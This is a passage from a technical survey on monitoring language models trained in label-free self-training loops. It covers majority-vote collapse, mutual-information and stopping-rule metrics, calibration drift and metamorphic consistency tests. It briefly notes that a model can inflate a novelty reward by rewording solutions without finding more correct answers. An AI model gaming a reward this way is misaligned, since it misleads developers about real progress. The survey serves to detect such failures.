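The theory of sharpening predicts that majority voting removes correct answers that lose the vote. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority-vote rewards on the 30 AIME 2024 problems, without the answers, then tested it on the same problems. Pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 16.7%, but pass@16 fell from 32.4% to 16.7%.

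After training, pass@1 and pass@16 are equal, so the model solved five of the 30 problems on every attempt and never solved the other 25. Before training, it solved about ten on average when given 16 attempts. The 8-billion-parameter version started at 12.0% pass@1 and 39.4% pass@16 and ended at 20.0% on both. A developer who tracked only pass@1 would have recorded an improvement in both cases.

Pass@16 didn't always fall. When the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model on the much larger MATH training set, pass@16 rose from 30.8% to 35.9% on AIME 2025 but fell from 77.6% to 74.0% on AMC, another school contest.

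Zhou and colleagues tried to prevent the loss with a method called EVOL-RL. Its reward still scores every solution with the majority answer above all others. Within each group, a solution scores higher if its reasoning differs from the others, which they measure by comparing numerical representations of the texts. They also add a bonus for token entropy and allow larger updates towards unlikely tokens. Trained on AIME 2024, the smaller model reached 20.6% pass@1 and 40.9% pass@16 on the same problems.

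Each of these parts mattered in some settings. Removing the novelty reward lowered pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0% for a model trained on 500 MATH problems. For the model trained on AIME 2024, removing the entropy bonus hurt more, and pass@1 fell back to the starting model's 10.0%.

The entropy curves are less encouraging for monitoring. Under both methods, token entropy and answer length dropped sharply at first, and accuracy followed nearly the same path. The EVOL-RL runs recovered only later, while the majority-vote runs stayed at low entropy. A developer couldn't have told from the early curves which runs would recover.

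When a self-training loop rewards novelty, the novelty score becomes one of the loop's internal metrics and a weaker warning signal. The model can raise the score by wording its solutions differently, without finding more correct answers.

### A test across prompts

The entropy measures so far are computed on one prompt at a time. A model that answers 1 to everything and a model that answers every prompt correctly both have zero answer entropy on every prompt. To tell them apart, one has to check whether the answer depends on the prompt.

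*Mutual information* measures this dependence. Let $X$ be a prompt drawn from a fixed set and $A$ the model's final answer to it. Their mutual information is the average of how much more likely an answer is given its prompt than it is overall, on a logarithmic scale:

$$I(X;A)=\sum_{x,a}p(x,a)\log_2\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(a)}.$$

Splitting the logarithm gives $-\sum p(x,a)\log_2 p(a)$, which is the entropy of all answers pooled together, minus $-\sum p(x,a)\log_2 p(a\mid x)$, which is the average answer entropy per prompt. Therefore

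$$I(X;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid X).$$

Suppose there are four equally frequent prompts whose right answers are 3, 8, 12 and 15. All values in the table are in bits.

| Model's answers to the four prompts | $H(A)$ | $H(A\mid X)$ | $I(X;A)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 8, 12, 15, every time | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 to all of them, every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A random pick from 3, 8, 12 and 15 each time | 2 | 2 | 0 |
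| 8, 12, 15, 3, every time | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The test distinguishes the model that always answers 1 from the one that is always right, although $H(A\mid X)$ is zero for both. It also detects the model that guesses at random, whose pooled answers look normal.

Mutual information can't detect the model in the last row, which gives a different wrong answer to every prompt. Majority voting can even make such a model appear to improve. In the example with eight samples, answer entropy falls from 0.95 bits to zero during training. If the same thing happens on every prompt and the pooled answers stay as varied as before, mutual information rises by 0.95 bits, whether the majority answers are right or wrong. A rise in mutual information therefore isn't evidence that the model has improved, though a fall is still a warning.

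The test should also react while a fixed answer is still spreading. If a model consistently gives a different answer to each of 1,000 prompts, $I(X;A)$ is $\log_2 1000$, or 9.97 bits. It drops to 9.30 bits if the model switches to answering 1 on a tenth of the prompts, and to 5.48 bits if it does so on half. How much warning this gives depends on how fast the answer spreads, which in Shafayat and colleagues' run may have been too fast for occasional checks.

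The test requires only counting final answers, but it needs many samples per prompt. With a single sample, the estimated $H(A\mid X)$ is always zero, so even the random guesser appears to have 2 bits of mutual information. Shuffling the answers among the prompts and recomputing helps by showing how large a value chance alone produces. The prompts must also have varied answers. The value can never exceed 1 bit on yes-or-no questions, and a healthy model will score below the maximum on any set where many prompts share a right answer. The value is most useful when compared with the starting model's value on the same prompts.

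### Template collapse

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) applied the same decomposition to the model's written reasoning in *RAGEN-2*. They trained language-model agents on tasks such as box-pushing puzzles, web shopping and mathematics, with rewards from the tasks themselves. In many runs, the model's reasoning still varied between samples for the same prompt, but the reasoning for different prompts became interchangeable. They call this *template collapse*, which corresponds to the random guesser in the table.

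Reasoning texts are too long and varied to count like answers, so they estimated mutual information indirectly. For a batch of prompts, they used the model itself to compute the probability of each reasoning text under every prompt in the batch. They then counted how often the prompt that had produced a text also gave it the highest probability. If the reasoning ignores the prompt, this happens only by chance, which is 1.56% of the time with 64 prompts. The method needs no second model and no labels.

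In the runs with collapse, the mutual-information estimate fell before task success did, while entropy within prompts stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, the best version of the estimate had a modest rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, against −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy measures. But in one of the paper's own comparisons, on the box-pushing task, the estimate fell from 0.83 to 0.20 even though success rose from 12.9% to 16.8% when the model was trained on only the best and worst attempts at each puzzle.

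Wang, Gui and colleagues give an explanation that is relevant to self-training loops. When all solutions to a prompt earn similar rewards, the reward gives the update almost no direction. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus still affect the update, in the same way for every prompt, so they gradually erase the differences between the model's outputs for different prompts. To test this, the researchers ranked prompts by how much the rewards varied and trained a separate model on each quarter of the ranking. The success rate was 21.1% for the quarter with the most varied rewards and 11.0% for the quarter with the least varied. Entropy was similar in these two runs, at 2.02 and 1.87.

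A majority-vote loop also loses reward variation as its samples converge on the same answer, so the same mechanism could operate there. However, *RAGEN-2* doesn't test it on self-assigned rewards.

Testing the reasoning doesn't replace testing the answers. A model that repeats the details of each problem and then always answers 1 would score well on the reasoning test and zero on the answer test.

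### Fifteen rounds without a warning

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH for 15 rounds and recorded four common signals: reward variance, token entropy, distinct-n and 1 minus self-BLEU. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 42.99% in round 4 and fell to 28.93% by round 15. All four signals fluctuated without any pattern that marked the decline.

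The main text presents this run as R-Zero, a system in which one model invents questions and another learns to answer them, with majority votes as pseudo-labels. According to the appendix, the run used a simpler loop called Vanilla, which checked answers against the true ones. R-Zero's own run peaked at 48.74% in round 9 and ended at 44.32%. The finding about the four signals therefore comes from a single run whose rewards didn't depend on votes. The evidence is a chart of rescaled curves, with no test of whether any alarm threshold would have worked.

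One of the four signals, the variance of the reward on a prompt, adds very little in a majority-vote loop. With a vote share of $v$, this variance is $v(1-v)$, so it carries the same information as the vote share.

Entropy over distinct solution paths, meaning different ways of solving a problem, did follow the decline in the same run. The researchers measured it at five checkpoints by sampling eight solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. It was 1.91 in round 3, 1.85 at the peak, 1.54 in round 8 and 1.17 in round 15. Pass@8 fell from 75.4% at the peak to 55.6%. Token entropy and counts of word sequences didn't pick up this loss of diversity. The path measure needs no answer key, but it gave little advance notice, since it had dropped by only about 3% when accuracy peaked.

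### Learnable information gain

Wang, Li and colleagues proposed comparing each round's data with the data from the round before. Their measure, *learnable information gain*, works as follows.

1. Collect all questions and answers from round $t-1$ as plain text.
2. Fine-tune a small language model, $M_{t-1}$, on this text for one pass. They used Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, and started from a fresh copy each round.
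3. Use $M_{t-1}$ to score every text from round $t-1$ and from round $t$ by how hard it is to predict.
4. Subtract the average score of the old round from that of the new one.

Let $M_{t-1}(x)$ be the probability that the small model gives to a whole text $x$, and $|x|$ the number of tokens in the text. The score $s(x)$, and the gain $C_t$ of a round with data $\mathcal D_t$, are

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{|x|}\log\frac{1}{M_{t-1}(x)},\qquad C_t=\mathrm{mean}_{x\in\mathcal D_t}\,s(x)-\mathrm{mean}_{x\in\mathcal D_{t-1}}\,s(x).$$

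If the small model's loss is 1.2 per token on the old texts and 1.5 on the new ones, the gain is 0.3, and the new round contains patterns that the old one lacked. If the two rounds have the same distribution, the gain is zero however badly the small model fits, because its errors cancel in the subtraction.

The stopping rule ends the loop once $C_t$ has stayed below a tenth of the first round's gain for two rounds in a row. The researchers applied the rule after the fact to six loops, all of which eventually lost accuracy. The gain first dropped below this threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. The table gives accuracy on MATH in per cent, with the chosen round in brackets.

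| Loop | Last round | Stopped by $C_t$ | Stopped by labelled validation | Best checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vanilla | 28.93 (15) | 42.99 (4) | 42.99 (4) | 42.99 (4) |
| R-Zero | 44.32 (15) | 47.86 (8) | 48.62 (10) | 48.74 (9) |
| Average of six loops | 39.01 | 46.32 | 47.01 | 47.15 |

The rule recovered most of the lost accuracy without labels, though stopping by accuracy on labelled problems did slightly better. It tended to stop up to three rounds early. For Vanilla, Wang, Li and colleagues also claim six rounds' warning of the decline, which they date to round 9. But accuracy was already down by 4.7 points in round 8, so the actual warning was shorter.

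The measure adds only about 2% to the computation for an 8-billion-parameter model. Replacing the small model with one from another family did not change the round in which the alarm came, and neither did matching the lengths of the texts. With only a quarter of each round's data, the rule gave the same stopping round in 78% of trials. On Llama-3.1-8B and on a programming task, the alarm again came one round before the peak.

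What does the alarm mean, then? If the small model fitted the old round perfectly, the gain would be

$$C_t=D(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1})+H(p_t)-H(p_{t-1}),$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution of texts in round $t$, and both KL divergence and entropy are per token. The two parts can cancel. Suppose the old round consisted of two equally common texts of one token each, and the new round contains only one of them. The KL divergence is 1 bit and the entropy change is −1 bit, so the gain is zero, exactly as if nothing had changed. A low gain therefore covers both a loop that has settled down and one that is losing variety.

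The formula doesn't include correctness, so a round full of new mistakes is as hard to predict as a round full of new insights, and would keep the loop running. A model that began to write random text followed by a fixed answer, as in the collapse Shafayat and colleagues describe, would probably produce a high gain at first, because nothing in the previous round resembled that text. The mutual-information test on final answers is better at detecting this failure.

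The experiments also don't establish the rate of false alarms, because accuracy eventually fell in all six loops and stopping early was always the right choice. A loop that levelled off and stayed stable, like some of Shafayat and colleagues' runs on easy problems, might trigger the same alarm.

Changing the prompts can also distort the measure. In one test, the loop switched from mathematics to programming partway through. With the small model still fitted to the mathematics data, the alarm came two rounds after the accuracy peak. Refitting that model on the first programming round moved the alarm to one round before the peak. In a loop that draws fresh problems from outside, new questions alone could keep the gain high while the answers stagnate. The formula can be split into a part for questions and a part for answers given the question, and in such a loop the answer part would be the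 one to monitor.

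## Confidence and calibration across rounds

A model's confidence usually rises as its answers become less varied. The loop can compute confidence for every answer with very little computation, but confidence can substitute for accuracy only if answers at a given confidence level stay right equally often from round to round. Self-training changes how often they are right.

### Kinds of confidence

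*Token probability* measures confidence in the text, usually as the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. *Vote share* measures confidence in the final answer. A *stated percentage* is the number a model writes when asked how sure it is. P(True) is a related measure, the probability the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether its own answer is true.

Token probabilities, vote share and stated confidence can disagree. A model might answer 12 in all twenty of its solutions to a problem, which gives a vote share of 1, but word each solution differently, which lowers its token probabilities. It might then state 80% confidence in the answer.

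*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of getting language-model agents to state their confidence. With all three, stated confidence was well above the actual success rate, but it still helped to rank attempts by their chance of success.

Confidence scores can even fail to rank right answers above wrong ones. A common measure of this ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.47 for P(True) with Qwen3-1.7B, slightly below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

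### Two measures of calibration

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into $K$ bins by confidence, often ten bins of width 0.1. It then averages the difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_k$, weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_k)-\mathrm{conf}(B_k)\big|.$$

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between each answer's confidence $c_i$ and its correctness $z_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

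$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-z_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero, although its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.24, because the Brier score also penalises this lack of separation.

Both formulas need ground-truth labels, and pseudo-labels can't replace them. If the vote share on a problem is 0.625, then 62.5% of the samples match the pseudo-label by definition, so an ECE computed from vote shares and pseudo-labels is zero in every round.

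### Why confidence rises on wrong answers too

Majority-vote training multiplies the odds of the leading answer by the same factor whether that answer is right or wrong. In the first section's example, the leading answer has a vote share of 0.625 on each of 100 problems. If that answer is right on 60 of them, complete sharpening raises the ECE of the leading answers from 0.025 to 0.40, even though the accuracy of a single sampled answer improves. If it is right on only 40, ECE rises from 0.225 to 0.60 and the accuracy of a single sampled answer falls. A rising ECE therefore shows that confidence has risen further above accuracy, which can happen even in a loop that is improving.

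Drawing more samples doesn't solve the problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of wrong pseudo-labels. Either the model's most probable answer is wrong, or the sampled majority differs from the most probable answer by chance. With two possible answers, $m$ samples and a probability $\rho$ of the right answer, the chance of the second kind of mismatch is at most

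$$e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.375, such a mismatch would produce the right label. The probability of a mismatch is at most 13.5% with 64 samples and 0.03% with 256, so extra samples make the wrong label nearly certain.

In one of their runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Almost all its pseudo-labels were wrong from the start, yet the vote share climbed towards 1 as accuracy fell to zero. Their method updates more cautiously when the votes are split. This helps with chance errors but not here, because a unanimous wrong answer looks like the most reliable kind of label. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises earlier remedies for treating wrong pseudo-labels as a fixed property of the problem, when they can also develop during training.

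Wilson and colleagues found that rewarding confident answers produced updates measurably less close to the true-label update than majority voting did. A confidence reward favours the same kind of response on every prompt, so its errors don't cancel across a batch.

Could a loop train the model to state honest percentages? *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that a reward for correctness alone does not depend on stated confidence, so it never penalises a wrong percentage. One could add a penalty of $(c-z)^2$, as in the Brier score. But if $z$ only records whether a sample matches the majority, and the vote share is $v$, the average penalty is

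$$v(1-c)^2+(1-v)c^2,$$

which is smallest at $c=v$. The model would learn to state its vote share. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proposes using the accuracy of a whole group of samples as a training signal for confidence, and this would run into the same problem in a loop without an answer key.

### Overconfidence after training on true answers

Correct rewards can also make a model overconfident. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems with true answers and compared the average log-probability per token of right and wrong solutions. Before training, right solutions generally had higher probabilities. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them.

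They then changed how strongly training rewarded or penalised token entropy. A coefficient of −0.001, which pushes entropy down, made both effects stronger. Coefficients of +0.001 and +0.002 made them weaker, and the larger one helped more. The four runs ranked in the same order by overconfidence as by entropy collapse.

This is good evidence that pushing entropy down makes a model more confident in its mistakes. The evidence for worse calibration is weaker, because the study reports no ECE. Log-probabilities can't exceed zero, so when both averages approach zero, the gap between them must shrink even if the model still ranks right solutions above wrong ones. AUROC would help show whether the gap shrank for this reason or because the model got worse at ranking them.

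Training with true answers raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 20.4% to about 44%, even as the model became more confident in its wrong answers. A developer who stopped any run in which that confidence rose would therefore have stopped a successful one.

### Vote share against accuracy on AIME 2024

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B twice on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, once with majority votes and once with true answers. Vote share rose in both runs, but much faster with majority votes, where it soon reached its upper limit and accuracy levelled off around step 125.

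The starting model got 7.5% of its answers right. Training on majority-vote answers raised this to 22.1%, and training on true answers raised it to 62.7%. The 62.7% probably includes memorised answers, since the researchers trained and tested on the same problems. The majority-vote model gave consistent answers to most problems, even though more than three-quarters of its answers were wrong. Accuracy levelled off rather than fell, so this isn't silent degradation, but a vote share close to its limit was clearly a poor guide to accuracy.

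Yang, Xia and colleagues tried to limit this by giving less weight to problems whose samples had very few different answers. The vote share then rose more slowly and settled at a lower level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 22.1% in one version of the method and 23.5% in the other, so keeping confidence down did little to improve accuracy on these problems.

They also tracked a confidence score based on token probabilities while training Qwen3-8B on AMC problems. The whole distribution of scores moved upwards until about step 100. To combine scores from different steps, they shifted the older ones by the amount the distribution had moved. This aligns the distributions, but without labels we can't tell whether a shifted score still corresponds to the same chance of being right.

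### Calibration measured round by round

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured expected calibration error (ECE) over repeated rounds of self-improvement in Llama-2-7B-chat and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The models answered questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, then criticised and revised their own answers. ECE rose over the rounds, and by the fifth round high-confidence answers were right less often than in the first.

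In most of these experiments, the models revised their answers without weight updates, so the results apply only indirectly to self-training loops. Fine-tuning on self-correction data lowered ECE for Llama-2 but raised it for the other model.

Huang, Li and colleagues also tried to correct the confidence scores with *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's logits by a number chosen to bring confidence closer to accuracy. Correcting once, after all the rounds, gave the lowest ECE. Correcting only at the start left ECE relatively high, and for Llama-2 it ended well above the uncorrected level, so a correction fitted to an early round can't be relied on in a later one.

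### Estimating accuracy from confidence

*On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (2023) describes *unsupervised performance estimation* as the problem of estimating how well a deployed model performs on unlabeled data. Many solutions rely on confidence, and three common ones are variants of the same formula.

Let $q_t(c)$ be the share of answers with confidence $c$ in round $t$, and $f_t(c)$ the fraction of those answers that are right. The true accuracy is

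$$A_t=\sum_c q_t(c)\,f_t(c).$$

Without labels, one can measure $q_t$ but not $f_t$. The estimators replace $f_t$ with a fixed function $f^*$:

- **Mean confidence** uses $f^*(c)=c$, so an answer with confidence 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a right answer.
- **Thresholded confidence**, the method of Garg and colleagues from the first section, sets $f^*(c)$ to 1 above the threshold and 0 below it.
- **Monitoring tools** often fit $f^*$ to a labelled reference period and then apply it to new data. NannyML, an open-source monitoring library, calls its version confidence-based performance estimation.

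These methods can work well when the model is fixed and only the questions change. *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023) trained a second model to predict a language model's accuracy from its confidence scores. On multiple-choice datasets that the second model had not seen, its average error was 3.9 points with 200 unlabelled questions and 2.6 points with 1,000.

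In a self-training loop, the error of the estimate is

$$\sum_c q_t(c)\,\big[f^*(c)-f_t(c)\big].$$

The reward raises confidence in answers without making them correct, so $f_t(c)$ falls below $f^*(c)$ at high confidence. Garg and colleagues note that a threshold giving the correct estimate also exists for the new data, but finding it requires labels from the current round, which could be used to measure accuracy directly.

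In an invented example with 1,000 questions, the model is slightly overconfident before training. After five rounds, nearly all its answers have high confidence, and slightly fewer are right. The threshold is 0.6, and the recalibrated estimate subtracts the two points of overconfidence found before training.

| Invented example | Before training | After five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with high confidence | 680 at 0.86, of which 575 right | 950 at 0.94, of which 620 right |
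| Answers with low confidence | 320 at 0.36, of which 105 right | 50 at 0.54, of which 20 right |
| True accuracy | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Estimate from mean confidence | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Recalibrated estimate | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Estimate from thresholded confidence | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| ECE | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.31 |

Mean confidence implies that accuracy rose by 22 points, when it actually fell by 4. The other two estimates are exactly right before training because they were set using labelled data from that time, but after training they are off by 26 and 31 points. An estimate that matches accuracy at the start may therefore be wrong in later rounds.

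### Confidence combined with a few labels

Confidence becomes useful again when people check the answers on a random sample of current items, called an *audit sample*. For each round, one can subtract the model's accuracy on this sample from its mean confidence on the same items. In the invented example, this gap grows from 2 points to 28.

Even a small audit can detect a 28-point gap between confidence and accuracy. With 200 checked answers and an accuracy of 0.64, the margin of error is about 7 points, which is too wide to establish a 4-point loss in accuracy. If the gap grows, developers should stop relying on the loop's own metrics. They should base the decision to roll back on the audited accuracy, because the gap can also grow while accuracy improves.

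The second useful number is the error rate among unanimous answers. Unanimous samples give no update, so the loop's reward for that problem can't correct a wrong answer, though training on other problems sometimes can. Wilson and colleagues found that held-out problems with a wrong majority answer gained a correct majority about three times as often as resampling alone would explain. If the error rate among unanimous answers stays high from round to round, training on other problems is correcting too few of these errors.

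The unanimous group also changes as training continues. Harder problems join it, so its error rate can rise even if no majority answer has changed. Following the problems that were unanimous before training avoids this, because any real increase in errors on them must come from answers that got worse. However, this fixed group leaves out problems on which a rare right answer disappears, because the samples disagreed on those at the start. A count of unanimous errors across all problems includes them, so it makes sense to track that count as well.

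## Consistency and metamorphic tests

A self-training loop raises a model's confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Instead of relying on confidence, a consistency test changes a question in a known way and checks whether the answer changes as it should. This requires no ground-truth labels.

Software engineers introduced the idea in 1998 as *metamorphic testing*. Suppose a programmer wants to test a function that squares numbers but has no table of squares. Whatever the function returns for 7.3, it must return the same for −7.3. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a rule, or *metamorphic relation*, as

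$$\mathcal R_i(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\Rightarrow\;\mathcal R_o\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)\big).$$

In a metamorphic test, the original question is called the source and the changed one is called the follow-up. If the two inputs satisfy the relation $\mathcal R_i$, their outputs must satisfy the relation $\mathcal R_o$. For the function $f(x)=x^2$, $\mathcal R_i$ is $x_2=-x_1$ and $\mathcal R_o$ is $f(x_2)=f(x_1)$. A *violation* occurs when the inputs satisfy $\mathcal R_i$ but the outputs do not satisfy $\mathcal R_o$.

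### Four kinds of relation

In an *invariance* relation, the question changes but the correct answer does not. If Ana buys 3 pens at 4 euros each, she pays 12 euros, and the total stays the same if Ana becomes Omar or the sentences are reworded. Renaming a variable from $x$ to $t$ is another such change. Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question may change the letter of the right option but not its content. Cho and colleagues found that GPT-4 violated such a relation when it judged whether one sentence followed from another. Its verdict changed from "neutral" to "entailment" after a paraphrase.

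Under a *required-change* relation, the answer must change in a specific way. If each pen costs twice as much, the total must double to 24, and if Ana also buys a 5-euro notebook, it must rise by 5. A weaker version requires only that the answer differ from the old one. After *GeoLaux* (2025) changed the numbers in 159 geometry problems and people checked the new versions, the models almost never repeated the old answers. Models did worse in *MatheMagic* (2025), which changed the rules of arithmetic and showed examples of the new rules. Even the strongest models reverted to ordinary arithmetic more often than chance would explain. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) alters problems so that the original solution method no longer works.

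*Coherence* relations come from logic and probability. A model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to rain tomorrow must assign 0.3 to no rain, and at most 0.7 to both rain and wind.

An *inverse check* works backwards from an answer to see whether it reproduces the given values. Suppose a shirt costs 40 euros after a 20% discount, and a model wrongly says that it cost 48 before. Taking 20% off 48 gives 38.40 instead of 40, which reveals the error. This check provides a ground-truth label if a program does the calculation, but it is only a consistency test if the model does. *ReverseMath* (2026) builds reversed problems by hiding a number, supplying the answer and asking for the hidden number, and a second model verifies that the solution is unique. For the shirt, the reversed question would be which discount reduces 48 euros to 40. The correct reply is 16.7%, which exposes the error because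 the original discount was 20%. But a model that wrongly takes percentages of the final price would reply 20%, because 8 is 20% of 40, and its wrong answer would pass the check.

### What a violation proves

If two answers break a valid relation, at least one of them is wrong. So if the relation fails on a share $v$ of the pairs, at least $v/2$ of all the answers are wrong. Answers that satisfy the relation can still be wrong.

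Cho and colleagues measured how often this happens by running their tests on datasets with known answers. In about 53% of the tests, the relation held and the source answer was right. In about 27%, it held although the source answer was wrong, so about a third of the passes had a wrong source answer. The tests flagged only about a quarter of the wrong source answers. In another 11% of tests, the relation failed although the source answer was right, which often indicates an error in the follow-up answer that a label for the source alone would miss.

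The pen problem shows why a test set needs both invariance and required-change relations.

| Model's behaviour | Question reworded | Price doubled | 5-euro notebook added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right every time | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Answers 1 to everything | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Answers 0 to everything | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Always counts one pen too many | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A model that gives every prompt the same answer passes all invariance tests. Required-change tests normally catch it, but a model that always answers 0 passes any test that requires the answer to double. In practice, both the science model of Rahman and colleagues and a majority-vote model in *Co-rewarding* (2025) converged on 0. Tests that require the answer to increase by a fixed amount catch such models.

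The collapsed science model also contradicted itself within single responses. On one question it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. Comparing the final answer with the last result in the reasoning would have caught this without a second prompt.

The last row of the table is a model with a consistent misconception. It is wrong every time and passes all three tests.

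### Chess positions and forecasts

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied these tests where people can't judge the answers. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than humans, scores a position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling rights can't change who is winning. On 200,000 such positions, the engine's scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

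Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A targeted search for bad positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. A few hundred randomly chosen prompts would probably miss failures this rare.

Language models were much less consistent. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for probabilities of future events, scored each violation from 0 to 1, and counted those above 0.2 as strong. They then told the model to write the opposite question first and answer both together.

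| Strong violations by GPT-4 | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| Prompt aimed at negation | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |

The new prompt helped with negation, but violations rose slightly on the other two checks, by about five each. The rate for Bayes' rule is high partly because its score is the square root of the discrepancy, so a gap of 0.04 scores 0.2.

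Randomness, measured by asking the identical question four times, accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but granted it when the same suspect was given a worse criminal record.

Does consistency track accuracy? Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, compared forecasters built on eight language models, using questions whose outcomes were known. They treated each forecast as a price and measured the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against inconsistent prices. For an event with forecast $p$ and its negation with forecast $q$, the profit is

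$$V=-2\ln\!\Big(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\Big).$$

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation give an inconsistency score of 0.010, while forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.057. Both pairs have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1, but the error counts for more when the forecasts are close to 0 or 1.

The table shows the correlation between this measure and the Brier score for five of the ten checks. A positive value means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. $F(P)$ is the forecast for an event $P$.

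| Rule | Forecasting-site questions | News questions | Forecaster that always says 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $F(P)+F(\neg P)=1$ | 0.60 | −0.36 | Passes |
| Same forecast for a paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | Passes |
| $F(P\vee Q)=F(P)+F(\neg P\wedge Q)$ | 0.20 | 0.63 | Fails |
| $F(P)\,F(Q\mid P)=F(P\wedge Q)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 | Fails |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | Fails |

Paleka and colleagues note that a constant forecast of 50% passes some consistency checks. By their formulas, it passes seven of the ten and fails only the last three in their table. On the news questions, those three also had the highest correlations with accuracy. This suggests choosing checks that an uninformative answer can't pass.

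The correlations were measured across different models, though, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so they don't establish that violations will rise when one model gets worse from round to round. Paleka and colleagues also left out forecasters that did worse than random guessing, so the results don't cover badly degraded models.

### How a loop learns to pass

Majority voting rewards agreement between answers to the same prompt, which can also make answers to a prompt and its paraphrase agree. In the first section's example, a model answers 12 with probability 0.625 and 15, the right answer, with probability 0.375. If the paraphrase has the same probabilities, single answers to the two versions differ 47% of the time. Complete sharpening lowers this to zero, with the model answering 12 to both. If the probabilities are swapped for the paraphrase, sharpening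 raises disagreement from 53% to 100%.

So a violation rate based on single samples can fall just because the model's answers have become less random. Sampling several answers to each version and comparing the most common ones removes most of this effect. In the example, the two versions would already agree before training, so the false improvement would disappear.

Some loops, such as the one in *Co-rewarding*, reward a model for giving the same answer to a question and its rephrased version. A paraphrase test then measures what the loop already optimizes, so a low violation rate mainly shows that training achieved its goal.

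Warning tests should therefore use relations that the loop doesn't reward or use to select data. In a similar test, Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the profit from violations of a chosen check. The forecasts became more consistent on that check, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved. Unrewarded relations therefore seem to stay informative when another check improves. But the experiment adjusted forecasts after the model had made them, and training the model's weights could have wider effects.

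### Violations that come from faulty tests

A rewritten question sometimes has a different answer. The model may then be right both times, and the violation is a false alarm.

In the largest of these studies, Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier research and applied 36 of them to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 in 561,267 tests. The violation rate averaged 18% per relation and ranged from 0% to 80%. They read more than 900 of the violations and judged about 62% to be real errors. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the same testing tool, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task.

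Faulty transformations were the most common cause of false alarms. One relation added spelling mistakes and turned "capital" in "What is the capital of Chile?" into "apitpul". Other false alarms arose when the software compared answers. It sometimes failed to match two ways of saying that the answer was unknown, or treated "son" and "successor" as a contradiction when both were correct.

Repeating failed tests doesn't filter out false alarms caused by faulty transformations. When Cho and colleagues ran the failed tests ten times in total, 46% of these false alarms recurred in every run, compared with 21% of the real errors. Each run reuses the same badly rewritten question, whereas a model's own errors often vary between runs.

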